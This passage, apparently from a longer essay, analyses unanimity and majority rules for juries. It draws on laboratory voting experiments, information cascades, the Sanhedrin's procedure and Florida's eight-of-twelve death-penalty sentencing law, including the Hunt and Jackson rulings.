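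Some evidence suggests that real jurors herd. Burghardt, Rand and Girvan (2019), in *Inferring models of opinion dynamics from aggregated jury data*, fitted several models to final votes and deliberation times from different places and periods. In the best one, jurors influence each other and also become more attached to their own opinions over time. But jurors who influence each other may be sharing good evidence rather than just giving in, and it is hard to tell which from vote counts and deliberation times alone.

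*Law and the Epistemology of Disagreements* takes nearly the opposite view of dissent. It argues that people should become less confident when they learn that an equally capable person reached a different conclusion from the same information, so one dissenting appellate judge should be enough to prevent a guilty sentence. The table supports part of this argument, since a single dissent among jurors known to be independent reduces the odds of guilt from 1,024:1 to 64:1. But those odds still exceed the 9:1 needed for conviction, and if the jurors may not be independent, the dissent can strengthen the case for guilt.

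Under a unanimity rule, every conviction by a twelve-person jury has twelve guilty votes, so courts can't tell from the vote count alone whether the jurors agreed independently or some followed the rest.

### The Sanhedrin's procedure

The Sanhedrin's rule of acquitting a defendant whom every judge voted to condemn avoids this problem, because the court didn't need unanimity to convict. *When Consensus Acquits* describes the procedure for capital cases. A bench of 23 could acquit by a majority of one but needed a majority of two to convict, or at least thirteen votes if every judge voted. Judges could change their votes toward acquittal but not toward conviction. The most junior judges voted first so that they wouldn't defer to their seniors. Two scribes recorded the judges' reasons, and the court reconsidered the case overnight.

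If the judges were independent, were right 80% of the time and voted informatively, this court would convict about 1 in 8,000 innocent defendants. It would acquit about 0.8% of guilty ones, mostly because all 23 judges voted to convict. If a ruler forced every judge to vote to convict in 1% of trials, a court that accepted unanimous convictions would convict about 1% of innocent defendants, roughly eighty times the earlier rate. Under the Sanhedrin's rule the ruler would gain nothing by forcing a unanimous vote, though guilty defendants in those trials would also go free.

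The rule also reverses the incentive a juror has under unanimity. If the last judge has seen 22 guilty votes and wants to convict, she has to vote not guilty, because another guilty vote would acquit the defendant. The order of voting can therefore matter, and Dekel and Piccione's theorems don't cover a rule under which an extra guilty vote can lead to acquittal. A lone dissent is also harder to interpret than in the table above, since the judge who casts it may be convinced of guilt.

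A ruler could try to get around the rule by ordering one judge to dissent. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that this would be expensive because the judge would have to give reasons for the court to record and examine, and the judge might change sides overnight. Suppose a conviction is worth 10 to the ruler, corrupting the whole bench costs 6, and arranging a convincing dissent costs another 5. Spending 6 on a unanimous vote would not produce a conviction, and adding the dissent would raise the total to 11, more than the conviction is worth.

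If a dissent is easy to stage, the rule stops working. In the example with five jurors, suppose half of the juries under outside pressure include a token dissenter. A vote of four to one then gives odds of guilt of only 7.5 to 1, which isn't enough to convict at a threshold of 0.9. *When Consensus Acquits* accepts that the rule wouldn't have helped with Poland's Constitutional Tribunal after 2015, where the governing party needed only a reliable majority and dissenting judges kept publishing their opinions. The rule is better suited to preventing show trials, in which a regime wants to be certain of convicting a particular person. It would also be a poor fit for American juries because they give no reasons for their verdicts, so a dissent would be little harder to stage than an agreement.

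## What laboratory juries do

In a laboratory, researchers set whether the "defendant" is guilty and know every player's signal, so they can measure how often people vote guilty on an innocent signal and how often a group convicts an innocent defendant. Court records don't show what each juror privately made of the evidence, and for most verdicts nobody can check whether the defendant was guilty.

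### Colored balls as evidence

The standard experiment uses two jars, one with mostly red balls and the other with mostly blue. The researchers pick a jar at random and keep it hidden. Each player privately sees one ball from it, and the group then votes on which jar it is. If the red jar stands for a guilty defendant, a red ball is a guilty signal and a vote for red is a guilty vote. If 70% of the balls in each jar match the jar's name, p is 0.7.

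Everyone in a group earns the same amount, which depends only on the verdict and the jar. These payments set the threshold of reasonable doubt, q. It is one half if both errors cost the players the same, and two thirds if a false conviction costs twice as much as a false acquittal.

The design closely follows the basic model, including its independent signals and its rule that a split vote leads to acquittal. It can therefore test whether people vote as the model predicts, but not whether real trials resemble the model.

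### Groups of three, six and nine

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey used groups of three and six, with p = 0.7 and q = 0.5. When players couldn't communicate and conviction required a unanimous vote, players with an innocent signal voted guilty 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% of the time in groups of six. The theory predicts this increase with group size.

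*Information Aggregation and Equilibrium Selection in Committees* (Ali, Goeree and colleagues, 2007), a working version of their 2008 study, repeated the experiment with groups that stayed together for 30 rounds. The results were almost the same, at 35% and 52%. *Unanimous rules in the laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2017) used groups of nine. The table compares the symmetric equilibrium with the results for the groups of three and six in the first experiment and for the groups of nine.

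| Players | Guilty votes on innocent signals, predicted | Observed | False conviction rate, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 36% | 14% | 19% |
| 6 | 65% | 48% | 19% | 3% |
| 9 | 77% | 53% | 20% | Near zero |

As groups grew, individual votes changed as predicted, but false convictions became less common instead of more common. Groups of three convicted 12 of 63 innocent defendants, and groups of six convicted 1 of 34. A modest shortfall in guilty votes is enough to explain this. Players in groups of six also voted guilty on only 90% of guilty signals. Overall, each had about a 61% chance of voting to convict an innocent defendant, compared with 76% in equilibrium. Raising these to the sixth power gives the chance that all six vote to convict, which is 5% rather than 19%.

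The comparison with majority rule also went against the theory. For groups of six, the symmetric equilibrium predicts a false conviction rate of 19% under unanimity and 7% when four votes are enough to convict. In the experiment, groups under unanimity convicted fewer innocent defendants than groups under majority rule. The first laboratory test therefore found many votes that looked strategic, but not the increase in false convictions that they were supposed to cause.

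Players also differed widely, which averages don't show. In the groups of nine, Bouton and colleagues found that 31% of players always voted not guilty on an innocent signal, while 41% always voted guilty. If groups were formed at random, the first kind of player would be enough to acquit about 89% of innocent defendants and about 58% of guilty ones. Groups under the unanimity rule reached the wrong verdict 38% of the time, mostly by acquitting the guilty, compared with 12% under majority rule.

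Unanimity did much better when innocent signals were strong. In another version, innocent defendants produced an innocent signal 30% of the time, and guilty defendants produced one only 1% of the time. One innocent signal outweighs eight guilty signals, so a single player who sees one should block the conviction. Groups made mistakes in 10% of cases under unanimity and 29% under majority rule.

### Allowing for mistakes

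Guarnaschelli and colleagues account for their results with quantal response equilibrium, a concept that McKelvey and Palfrey had introduced in 1995. In a quantal response equilibrium, people choose better options more often than worse ones but sometimes make mistakes. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, and everyone allows for the mistakes of others. In the usual version, a player votes guilty with probability

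1 / (1 + e^(−λD)),

where D is her expected gain from voting guilty instead of not guilty, and λ measures how closely she responds to it. If λ is zero, she is tossing a coin. As λ grows, she comes closer to always making the best choice.

One vote seldom decides the verdict under unanimity, so D is small and a mistaken vote lowers a juror's expected payoff only slightly. Mistakes also tend to favor the defendant, because a single mistaken not guilty vote blocks a conviction. Under majority rule, a few mistaken guilty votes can produce a false conviction. The table shows the resulting false conviction rates for six players with p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, where a correct verdict pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0.

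| λ | Four votes needed | Six votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1.5% |
| 25 | 17% | 15% |
| No mistakes | 7% | 19% |

In this example, even fairly rare mistakes make unanimity the safer rule for the innocent. With λ = 10, unanimity is safe largely because the group hardly ever convicts anyone, guilty or innocent. The players' actual votes were less noisy than with λ = 10 but noisier than with λ = 25.

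The version that Guarnaschelli and colleagues fitted to their data gives false conviction rates of 18.7% when conviction requires four votes and 6.9% when it requires six. Cates (2025), in *QRE vs Nash equilibrium*, points out that they used a different λ for each rule to get a good fit. Adjusting λ separately for each rule can match many patterns, so the fit supports their explanation less than it seems to. But the reversal still disappears in the table, where λ is the same under both rules.

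### Twelve voters

The fullest comparison of simultaneous and sequential voting, *An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* (Anderson, Holt and colleagues, 2022), used juries of twelve. Students at the College of William & Mary saw marbles drawn from one of two cups. Three of the four marbles in each cup matched the cup's name, so p was 0.75. Everyone earned $4 for a correct verdict, $2 for a false acquittal and nothing for a false conviction, so q was two thirds. The instructions never mentioned juries, guilt or innocence.

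In six sessions the twelve players voted simultaneously, and in ten they voted in an order drawn at random for each round, with every vote announced. Sequential voting stopped once the verdict was settled. In each session, conviction required all twelve votes in ten rounds and at least ten votes in the other ten. The next table gives the share of guilty votes for each signal and the share in the symmetric equilibrium, which is the same for both procedures.

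| Rule and signal | Predicted | Simultaneous | In sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, innocent signal | 72% | 19% | 56% |
| Unanimity, guilty signal | 100% | 78% | 97% |
| Ten votes, innocent signal | 39% | 15% | 35% |
| Ten votes, guilty signal | 100% | 80% | 93% |

When players voted simultaneously, their votes on innocent signals were far from the prediction. An earlier paper on these sessions suggested that players might have been risk-averse, which would raise their threshold above two thirds. But risk aversion can't plausibly be the whole explanation. For 19% to be the equilibrium share under unanimity, players would have to consider a false conviction about 800 times as bad as a false acquittal, though it cost them only twice as much money. Risk aversion also wouldn't explain why so few players voted guilty on guilty signals, because all of them would do so in that equilibrium.

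When they voted in sequence, players were far more willing to vote guilty on either signal, and the verdicts changed accordingly.

| Rule and procedure | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, simultaneous | 0 of 39 | 21 of 21 |
| Unanimity, in sequence | 4 of 48 | 35 of 52 |
| Ten votes, simultaneous | 0 of 28 | 30 of 32 |
| Ten votes, in sequence | 7 of 46 | 18 of 54 |

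Juries that voted simultaneously under the unanimity rule acquitted every defendant, so they were right only in the 39 of 60 trials where the defendant was innocent. They earned no more than a jury that ignored the evidence and always acquitted. If half the defendants were guilty, such a jury would earn $3.00 per trial, while juries voting in sequence, at their observed error rates, would earn about $3.16 under unanimity and $3.36 under the ten-vote rule.

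### How much the counts can settle

When jurors voted in sequence, juries convicted 8% of innocent defendants under unanimity and 15% under the ten-vote rule. This fits the traditional view that unanimity better protects the innocent and is the opposite of what the symmetric equilibrium predicts, but the sample is too small to establish a difference. If innocent defendants were equally likely to be convicted under both rules, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in three. Even that estimate assumes the trials were independent, although the same twelve people voted in twenty of them.

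The simultaneous votes produced no false convictions, but 39 trials are too few for that to prove much. The symmetric equilibrium predicts that a unanimous jury will convict 6% of innocent defendants, and at that rate there is about a 9% chance of no false convictions in 39 trials. The individual votes are much better evidence. If all twelve players voted guilty as often as these players did on average, unanimity would be the safer rule, because they would convict an innocent defendant about once in 460,000 trials, compared with once in 3,300 under the ten-vote rule.

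The evidence for a difference between the two procedures is stronger. Anderson and colleagues treated each session as a single observation to avoid counting the same players' votes as independent. If the procedures did not differ, chance would produce a gap in false convictions as large as theirs about 9% of the time under unanimity and 2% of the time under the ten-vote rule. For guilty votes by players with innocent signals, chance would produce a gap as large as theirs about 1% of the time under either rule.

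### A misprinted prediction

The article gives 73% as the predicted chance that a jury needing ten votes will acquit a guilty defendant. This is actually the chance of conviction. With n = 12, k = 10, p = 0.75 and q = 2/3, the earlier formula for rules short of unanimity gives

r = [(1/2) × (1/3)^3]^(1/9) = 0.642.

Players with innocent signals then vote guilty 39% of the time, as the article correctly states, and each player's chance of voting to convict a guilty defendant is

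g = 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.3925 = 0.848.

The chance of at least ten guilty votes is

66 × 0.848^10 × 0.152^2 + 12 × 0.848^11 × 0.152 + 0.848^12,

or about 0.293 + 0.298 + 0.138 = 0.729. The predicted chance of acquittal is the remainder, about 27%. The appendix to the article writes the formula correctly, as one minus this sum, but then prints the sum itself. A rough check also exposes the mistake, because a guilty defendant would receive 12 × 0.848, or about 10.2, guilty votes on average, which is more than the ten required.

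Anderson and colleagues report that juries voting in sequence acquitted 31% of guilty defendants, averaged over sessions, and describe this as less than half the predicted rate. The corrected prediction is 27%, which is close to the observed rate. Simultaneous juries, which acquitted 30 of 32, were much further from the prediction than the article suggests. With the corrected figure, the theory again predicts that the ten-vote rule produces fewer errors of both kinds, with rates of 4% and 27%, compared with 6% and 58% under unanimity.

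### Early and late voters

In the symmetric equilibrium, a juror with an innocent signal votes guilty equally often whatever her place in the voting order. The players didn't behave this way. Under unanimity, when players voted in sequence, each of the 79 acquittals ended with exactly one not guilty vote. We can work out from the article's counts that players in the first two places cast 53 of these votes with innocent signals and 8 with guilty signals, while players in third place or later cast the other 18, all with innocent signals.

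Players who voted first or second voted guilty on 17 of 70 innocent signals (24%), close to the 19% in simultaneous votes. Players who voted third or later did so on 87 of 105 (83%). The overall figure of 56% combines these two very different rates, neither of which matches the predicted 72%.

The first two voters were therefore the defendant's main protection, and 42 of the 100 roll calls ended with the first vote. When the first two didn't stop a conviction, later voters seldom did. In one round with an innocent defendant, eight of the twelve signals pointed to innocence, which made innocence 81 times as likely as guilt. The first four voters all had innocent signals, but all twelve jurors voted guilty.

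There was a similar effect in groups of six in the study by Ali and colleagues. Groups voting simultaneously convicted 2 of 131 innocent defendants, while groups voting in sequence convicted about 30 of 229. The researchers didn't test whether such differences were statistically significant, and the subjects, software and payments varied between some of the experiments. But the groups that stayed together are still a useful comparison, because a player's average chance of voting to convict an innocent defendant was about 66% under both procedures. If players had voted independently at that rate, groups of six would have convicted about 8% of innocent defendants. The actual rate was 1% when they voted simultaneously and 13% when they voted in sequence.

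Groups with the same average vote can therefore convict at different rates. In a simultaneous vote, a single player who nearly always votes to acquit when her signal is innocent can block a conviction, however willing the others are to convict. In a roll call, players who follow earlier guilty votes make unanimity more common than it would be if everyone voted independently.

### Seeing votes and imagining them

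In theory, each voter should consider the case in which everyone else votes guilty. The third voter has already seen part of this happen, which may explain why that voter did what the first would not. In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) tested how much seeing earlier votes helps.

Each participant in the experiment and two computers voted on whether a ball picked from a jar of ten was red or blue, and the majority decided. The participant knew how many of the ten were red, and the computers' votes depended on the color of the ball picked. If it was red, both computers voted red. If it was blue, each computer voted blue with a probability she knew, and red otherwise. She earned $2 if the majority was right.

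Her vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue. So she should always vote blue, even if nine of the ten balls are red. Unlike a juror in the earlier experiments, she doesn't have to guess how the others are playing or calculate odds.

In a 2012 version of the paper, Esponda and Vespa report that only 19% of participants had learned to vote this way after 40 rounds without feedback. With feedback after every round, 47% had. A different group saw the computers' votes before voting, and 78% voted correctly when the computers disagreed. The researchers then asked this group to advise someone who would vote without seeing the computers' votes. Only 21% gave the right advice, even after playing more than 90 rounds with the votes visible.

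So most people could work out what a vote revealed once they had seen it, but not when they had to imagine it. Niederle and Vespa (2023) call such mistakes "failures of contingent thinking" in *Cognitive Limitations*. Hints didn't help much in the voting experiment. Among participants without feedback, a full explanation of the right answer raised the share who voted correctly from 28% to 57%.

This fits the juries of twelve well. The first voter in a roll call has to imagine eleven guilty votes, just as she would in a secret ballot, and the first two voters behaved much like simultaneous voters. Later voters could respond to guilty votes they had seen. The comparison isn't exact, because participants in the sequential version with computers always voted last and had no later votes to imagine, while the ninth juror in a roll call still has to imagine three.

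The experiment also casts doubt on how earlier ones were interpreted. Researchers had taken a guilty vote on an innocent signal as a sign of strategic reasoning, but Esponda and Vespa suggest that some players may vote this way simply to avoid making the final decision themselves, without inferring anything from being pivotal.

Some evidence favors the more generous reading. Ward, in *Essays in Experimental Economics*, tested several variations on the jury game and found that many players voted as if they understood what being pivotal implied. In one variation, players largely failed to do this, perhaps because they had to draw conclusions from strategies that seemed counterintuitive. People's ability to reason this way may depend a lot on how natural the others' behavior seems to them.

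### Cascades and the equivalence theorem

Anderson and colleagues compared their roll calls with a simple cascade model like Ali and Kartik's, in which each player votes as if she alone were deciding. With p = 0.75, two guilty votes and an innocent signal put the odds of guilt at 3 to 1, above the 2 to 1 needed to convict. One guilty vote and an innocent signal make the odds even. So the first voter should follow her signal, and if she votes guilty, the second should follow his. If both vote guilty, everyone after them should vote guilty whatever their own signals.

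This model predicts the pattern under unanimity fairly well. Anderson and colleagues count cascades in 29 of the 39 roll calls that reached a third vote. The model does worse under the ten-vote rule, where players with innocent signals followed a run of guilty votes in 87 of 137 cases. It also predicts that even players with guilty signals will vote not guilty after an opening not guilty vote, but they did so in only 6 of 41 cases. In the symmetric equilibrium a player with a guilty signal always votes guilty, so the players were closer to the strategic prediction here, though most may simply have been following their own signals.

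Dekel and Piccione's theorem establishes only that simultaneous and sequential voting have the same equilibria when a conviction must be unanimous. Anderson and colleagues present the difference between their simultaneous and sequential juries as contrary to Dekel and Piccione's prediction. The difference does show that people don't vote the same way under both procedures, but it is consistent with the theorem, because the cascade, in which two jurors decide and ten follow, is one of the shared equilibria. The cascade is also the best equilibrium for these players under unanimity.

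Players voting by secret ballot have no way to agree on who those two are, but in a roll call the first two voters are the obvious choice. Ali and colleagues similarly suggest that different positions in the order may draw people toward equilibria in which they play different roles. On this view, the theorem is correct about what is possible, but the order of voting still affects which equilibrium people reach.

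We can't tell from the verdicts which equilibrium the players were closer to. Under unanimity, 5.9% of innocent defendants are convicted in the symmetric equilibrium and 6.25% under the plan with two deciders. The players convicted 4 out of 48, which is compatible with both. The equilibria differ more in the share of guilty defendants acquitted, 58% and 44% respectively, but the players acquitted 67%, more than in either. The best evidence for the cascade is how much more often players with innocent signals voted guilty when they voted third or later.

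The simultaneous sessions also provide a test of Dekel and Piccione's warning that apparent cascades can be deceptive. In those sessions, where players could not see other votes, players with innocent signals voted guilty 19% of the time. In the roll calls, players with innocent signals who had seen at least two guilty votes and no innocent votes voted guilty 83% of the time. The two groups were different people, but they came from the same university and had the same payoffs. Later voters in these roll calls were therefore almost certainly responding to the votes they saw.

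If two earlier players had followed their signals and voted guilty, a later player with an innocent signal was right, by the players' own standard, to vote guilty too. But an innocent defendant was in danger if the first two voters both received misleading signals or voted guilty without good reason, because few later voters would then stop the conviction.

Players became more cautious after a false conviction. In the next round, they were about 12 percentage points less likely to vote guilty under unanimity and about 14 points less likely under the ten-vote rule. False acquittals had no clear effect, perhaps because players still earned $2 from them.

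Real jurors may have reasons to conform that these players lacked. Anderson and colleagues cite an experiment by Hung and Plott in which people gave more weight to earlier votes when they were paid for agreeing with the group. A juror who wants to avoid an argument with eleven others has a similar incentive.

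## Unanimity in capital cases

In an American capital trial, the jury first decides whether the defendant is guilty. If it convicts, a second hearing determines whether he is sentenced to death or life in prison. All states require a unanimous vote to convict. According to the ABA Journal's *Nonunanimous death penalty verdicts upheld by Florida Supreme Court*, Florida and Alabama are the only states where courts can impose a death sentence on a split jury recommendation. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument is about verdicts of guilt, while the current legal dispute is about sentences.

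### Split verdicts of guilt

In 1972 the US Supreme Court upheld convictions by split juries in *Apodaca v. Oregon* and *Johnson v. Louisiana*. At the time, Oregon let ten of twelve jurors convict, and Louisiana let nine. In *Apodaca*, four justices thought the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees jury trial, required unanimity in both state and federal courts, and four thought it didn't require unanimity at all. Justice Lewis Powell broke the tie by holding that it required unanimity only in federal courts. In *Johnson*, the defendant argued that three votes to acquit were proof of a reasonable doubt. The court answered that a minority's doubts don't show that the majority ignored its duty.

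Neither Louisiana nor Oregon let split juries convict people of capital crimes. Louisiana required a unanimous verdict whenever death was a possible punishment, and Oregon required one for first-degree murder. *Ramos v. Louisiana*, which overruled *Apodaca* in 2020, concerned a man serving life in prison after a ten-to-two vote. The decision changed the law for other serious crimes but not for capital convictions, which already had to be unanimous.

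A 1996 proposal in California would similarly have kept unanimity only for capital cases. Feddersen and Pesendorfer called this "exactly the wrong thing to do". If a unanimity rule makes strategic jurors convict more innocent people, keeping it only for capital cases means using the worst rule in the cases where mistakes do the most harm.

With twelve jurors, p = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.9, the basic model supports them, since a ten-vote rule produces fewer errors of both kinds. But jurors may well want more certainty when a life is at stake. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Wang, Danforth-Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes English trials in which a conviction for theft could bring an automatic death sentence. The death penalty started at 40 shillings, so jurors often valued the stolen goods at 39. Blackstone called this kind of merciful false verdict "pious perjury". The next table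 shows the symmetric equilibrium if capital jurors have a higher threshold.

| Threshold | False convictions, ten votes | False convictions, unanimity | False acquittals, ten votes | False acquittals, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.45% | 0.69% | 24% | 65% |
| 99% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 34% | 79% |
| 99.9% | 0.0022% | 0.0017% | 41% | 86% |

At a threshold of 99%, an innocent defendant's risk of conviction is about 1 in 3,300 under either rule, and above that threshold unanimity is slightly safer. The jurors' caution matters much more than the choice between these two rules. Unanimity still frees far more guilty people, so Feddersen and Pesendorfer's objection remains strong on overall accuracy. But if capital jurors were this cautious, someone who cared only about innocent defendants would have no reason to object to the California proposal.

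Jury selection may make capital jurors less cautious. Prosecutors can remove people whose objections to the death penalty would prevent them from imposing it, and some of those people might also have demanded more proof of guilt.

Coughlan showed that either deliberation or the possibility of a mistrial can restore honest voting, which also weakens the case against unanimity in real guilt verdicts. "Exactly the wrong thing" is therefore too strong for real capital trials. Since *Ramos*, no state can adopt the California proposal.

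### From twelve votes to eight

Under Florida's 1972 death penalty statute, the jury only recommended a sentence, and the judge decided it. The US Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in *Spaziano v. Florida* (1984). It later ruled that a jury must find any aggravating factor needed for a death sentence. An aggravating factor is a circumstance that makes a murder punishable by death, such as killing for money. In *Hurst v. Florida* (2016), the court struck down Florida's system because judges made this finding themselves.

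Florida's legislature responded by requiring ten votes for death. Later in 2016, the state's supreme court held that the vote had to be unanimous, and in 2017 the legislature added that requirement to the statute. After its membership changed, the court reversed itself in *State v. Poole* (2020), holding that the jury had to be unanimous only about the aggravating factor. The statute still required a unanimous vote on the sentence until legislators changed it in 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Justices Rebuff Challenges to 8-4 Death Penalty Verdicts* (2025) connects the 2023 change to a school shooting case in which a split jury did not impose death.

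Under Florida's 2023 law, all twelve jurors must agree that at least one aggravating factor exists, but only eight must vote for death before the judge may impose it. If fewer than eight do, the sentence is life without parole. Alabama requires ten votes, and since 2017 its judges have not been able to impose death without them.

Michael James Jackson's case shows how much the date of a hearing can matter. In 2005, he and three others robbed James and Carol Sumner and buried them alive. His first jury recommended death by eight votes to four. *Hurst* entitled him to a new sentencing hearing. The COVID-19 pandemic and a tropical storm helped delay it until just after the 2023 law took effect. The new jury deliberated for a little over two hours and again split eight to four. The judge sentenced him to death, but a few months earlier that vote would have meant life in prison.

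He was one of many prisoners awaiting new hearings. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Amicus Briefs Submitted to Florida Supreme Court*, *Hurst* led to resentencing for about 150 people on Florida's death row. One of the briefs called the result a "quintessential game of chance".

### The rulings in Hunt and Jackson

Florida's supreme court upheld the eight-vote law on December 18, 2025. In *Michael H. Hunt vs. State of Florida* (2025), the majority reasoned that *Ramos* applies to verdicts and that a jury's recommendation of death isn't one. It relied on *Spaziano* to reject the argument that a death sentence based on a split recommendation is cruel and unusual punishment under the Eighth Amendment. It applied the same reasoning in *Michael James Jackson vs. State of Florida* (2025). WLRN's *Florida Supreme Court rejects challenges to death penalty law* (2025) reports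 that six justices joined the main opinions. Justice Jorge Labarga agreed with the results because of the court's recent precedents, but wrote that the law made Florida "the absolute outlier" among death penalty states.

Wang and colleagues, who represent Jackson, reply that the recommendation is in effect a verdict. The jurors recorded it on a form headed "jury verdict as to death penalty", and the judge can't impose death without eight votes. Wang and colleagues also cite *Andres v. United States* (1948), in which the US Supreme Court required unanimity on both guilt and punishment in a federal capital case. The supreme courts of Delaware and Connecticut have also found that the Constitution requires unanimity on such questions, though neither state still has the death penalty.

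They argue that for about two centuries, one juror who thought a death sentence was wrong could prevent it. She could refuse to convict when death was the automatic sentence or, later, when juries chose the sentence openly, refuse to vote for death. Florida asks jurors to set aside their moral views when deciding whether an aggravating factor exists, but then lets eight jurors outvote four on the moral question of whether the defendant should be sentenced to death.

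Jackson's lawyers face a difficulty because they accept that a state need not ask the jury about the sentence at all. If Florida could let the judge choose the sentence once the jury had found an aggravating factor, also requiring eight jurors to agree seems to give the defendant extra protection. They answer that once a state claims the community's approval for an execution, it has to obtain that approval in the traditional way. The principle is reasonable, but a state could satisfy it by taking the sentencing decision away from juries, which would leave defendants with less protection than the eight-vote rule gives them.

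The state court refused to rehear Hunt's case in March 2026 and Jackson's in April. In July, both men asked the US Supreme Court to take their cases. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Busharis, Fisher and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about unanimity for Hunt. They also argue that the state can't apply the new rule to crimes committed while the 2017 law was in force. The US Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for October 13 and the list for November 9 contain no ruling on either petition.

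### What each side has in its favor

The most obvious argument for unanimity in sentencing is that an execution is irreversible, so the state should not carry one out while a third of the jurors object. A juror who voted guilty may still have some doubt, and refusing to vote for death keeps the defendant alive long enough for new evidence to emerge.

Unanimity also gives members of a minority group votes that the other jurors can't ignore. If a group makes up 15% of eligible jurors and courts choose juries at random, 86% of twelve-person juries include at least one member of the group. Only about 2% include five or more, the number needed to prevent a death sentence under Florida's rule. Wang and colleagues quote Justice Brett Kavanaugh's warning in *Ramos* that split verdicts can "negate the votes of black jurors". Discussion may also end sooner when eight jurors can decide without the dissenters,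 whatever group they belong to. Jackson's jury is at best weak evidence of this, because a jury that had to be unanimous might have been just as quick.

These arguments also concern whether the public accepts the sentence. Death sentences are supposed to express the conscience of the community, and an eight-to-four vote is harder to see that way, especially after prosecutors have removed the strongest opponents of the death penalty from the jury pool.

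Supporters of the 2023 law worried about the power of a single juror. Senator Blaise Ingoglia, its sponsor, complained of "activist jurors", and Representative Berny Jacques said that "a small handful of jurors" could derail justice. The problem is real if some people hide their opposition to the death penalty during jury selection. If 3% of selected jurors would never vote for death, 31% of juries of twelve include at least one, and under unanimity that juror decides the sentence whatever the crime. The chance of five such jurors on one jury is about 1 in 64,000. Many people would also think that a nine-to-three vote for death expresses the community's view clearly enough, and would see a life sentence after it as a defeat for the majority.

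Two people who commit equally serious murders may therefore get different sentences because of who happened to serve on their juries. Whether an eight-vote rule reduces or increases this disparity depends on how divided jurors are. The table shows the chance of a death sentence in identical cases, assuming that jurors decide independently.

| Share of jurors who favor death | Eight votes needed | Ten votes needed | Twelve votes needed |
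|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 1.9% | 0.02% |
| 70% | 72% | 25% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 89% | 28% |

If 90% of jurors favor death, two juries reach different sentences about 41% of the time under unanimity and less than 1% of the time under the eight-vote rule. If 70% favor death, they differ about 3% of the time under unanimity and 40% of the time under the eight-vote rule. Inconsistency is therefore a good argument against unanimity for crimes that nearly everyone thinks deserve death, but it favors unanimity when more people disagree.

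Mistrials are a stronger argument against requiring unanimity at the guilt stage, where about 6% of felony juries hang nationally. In Florida, the defendant receives a life sentence if fewer than eight jurors vote for death, and under the 2017 law a single vote against death had the same effect. Requiring unanimity there would therefore cause no retrials over the sentence. But in California, if the jury can't agree on the penalty, there is a second penalty trial.

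### Voting on what someone deserves

A strategic juror treats the others' guilty votes as evidence that the defendant is guilty. This inference may make little sense at sentencing. Jackson admitted his guilt and asked the jury to consider his brutal childhood and the religious life he had since adopted. Jurors who believed everything he said could still disagree about whether he should die.

Suppose that jurors disagree only about morality and that each wants the sentence she considers right. The twelfth juror then learns only about the others' values from their eleven votes for death, so being pivotal gives her no reason to vote against her own view. Everyone votes sincerely under any voting rule, and requiring more votes for death can only reduce the number of death sentences. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's reversal doesn't occur, and the traditional argument for unanimity holds without assuming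 that jurors are naive.

The sentencing decision does involve some questions of fact, such as whether a defendant's remorse is sincere or whether he will be dangerous in prison, and one juror might judge these better than another. One could also hold that there is a correct answer about what a murderer deserves, and that each juror's moral impression is a fallible signal of it. The mathematics would then apply, but nobody could estimate p, because nobody could check how often the signals were right. A juror who believes execution is wrong is also unlikely to decide that she is mistaken because the other eleven voted for death.

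Florida's sentencing rule also resembles the basic model in that a vote short of the required number settles the matter in the defendant's favor. Still, neither stage of a capital trial fits the model completely. Jurors at the guilt stage do have a fact to discover, as in the model, but a split vote there leaves the case undecided.

Wang and colleagues count 16 new death sentences in Florida since the 2023 law took effect, 12 of them after split votes. If the jurors had voted the same way under a unanimity rule, only four of these sentences would have been possible. But some juries would probably have kept deliberating, and either side might have given way. Nationally, about a third of the 23 death sentences in 2025 came from split votes in Florida and Alabama. Wang and colleagues also cite figures suggesting that people resentenced in Florida are twice as likely to receive death under the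 new law as under the unanimity rule. Those figures compare different prisoners with different crimes, so they don't isolate the effect of the law.

Requiring more votes for a death sentence could be especially valuable to innocent people who have been convicted. Suppose that, because of lingering doubts, each juror votes for death with probability 60% when the defendant is innocent and 80% when he is guilty. Under an eight-vote rule, 44% of the convicted innocent and 93% of the convicted guilty are sentenced to death. Under unanimity, the figures are 0.2% and 7%. Most of the guilty are also spared under unanimity, but a death sentence is much better evidence that the defendant is guilty.

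The sentencing rule could also affect the verdict. A juror who is sure she can prevent an execution later may be more willing to convict now. Suppose that jurors regard imprisoning an innocent person for life as 9 times as bad as freeing a guilty one, and executing an innocent person as 99 times as bad. Their threshold for conviction is then 90% if they expect a life sentence and 99% if they expect death. In the basic model with unanimous guilt verdicts and p = 0.8, a jury expecting death convicts about 30 of every 100,000 innocent defendants, while a jury expecting life convicts about 690. Unanimity in sentencing could therefore prevent executions of innocent people but send more innocent people to prison. The comparison is extreme because real jurors are rarely certain of the sentence when they decide guilt.

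### What exonerations can show

Gross and colleagues estimate that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death are innocent. We can't tell from this estimate whether a ten-vote rule would have convicted more or fewer innocent people. Even Louisiana and Oregon, which allowed split verdicts in other cases, required unanimity for capital convictions, so there are no modern American capital defendants convicted under a weaker rule to use as a comparison.

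Some people who were later exonerated had been found guilty by unanimous juries that then split over the sentence. In Florida, jurors recommended death for Clemente Aguirre-Jarquin by votes of seven to five and nine to three for two murders, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2018. In Alabama, a jury voted ten to two for the death of Anthony Ray Hinton, who went free in 2015 after nearly thirty years on death row. Another Alabama jury recommended life for Walter McMillian, but the judge sentenced him to death, and he went free in 1993.

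If Florida and Alabama had required unanimity for a death sentence, these men might have received life sentences, but they would still have been wrongly convicted. Louisiana's exonerations after split votes do concern verdicts of guilt, but in cases where death was not a possible punishment.

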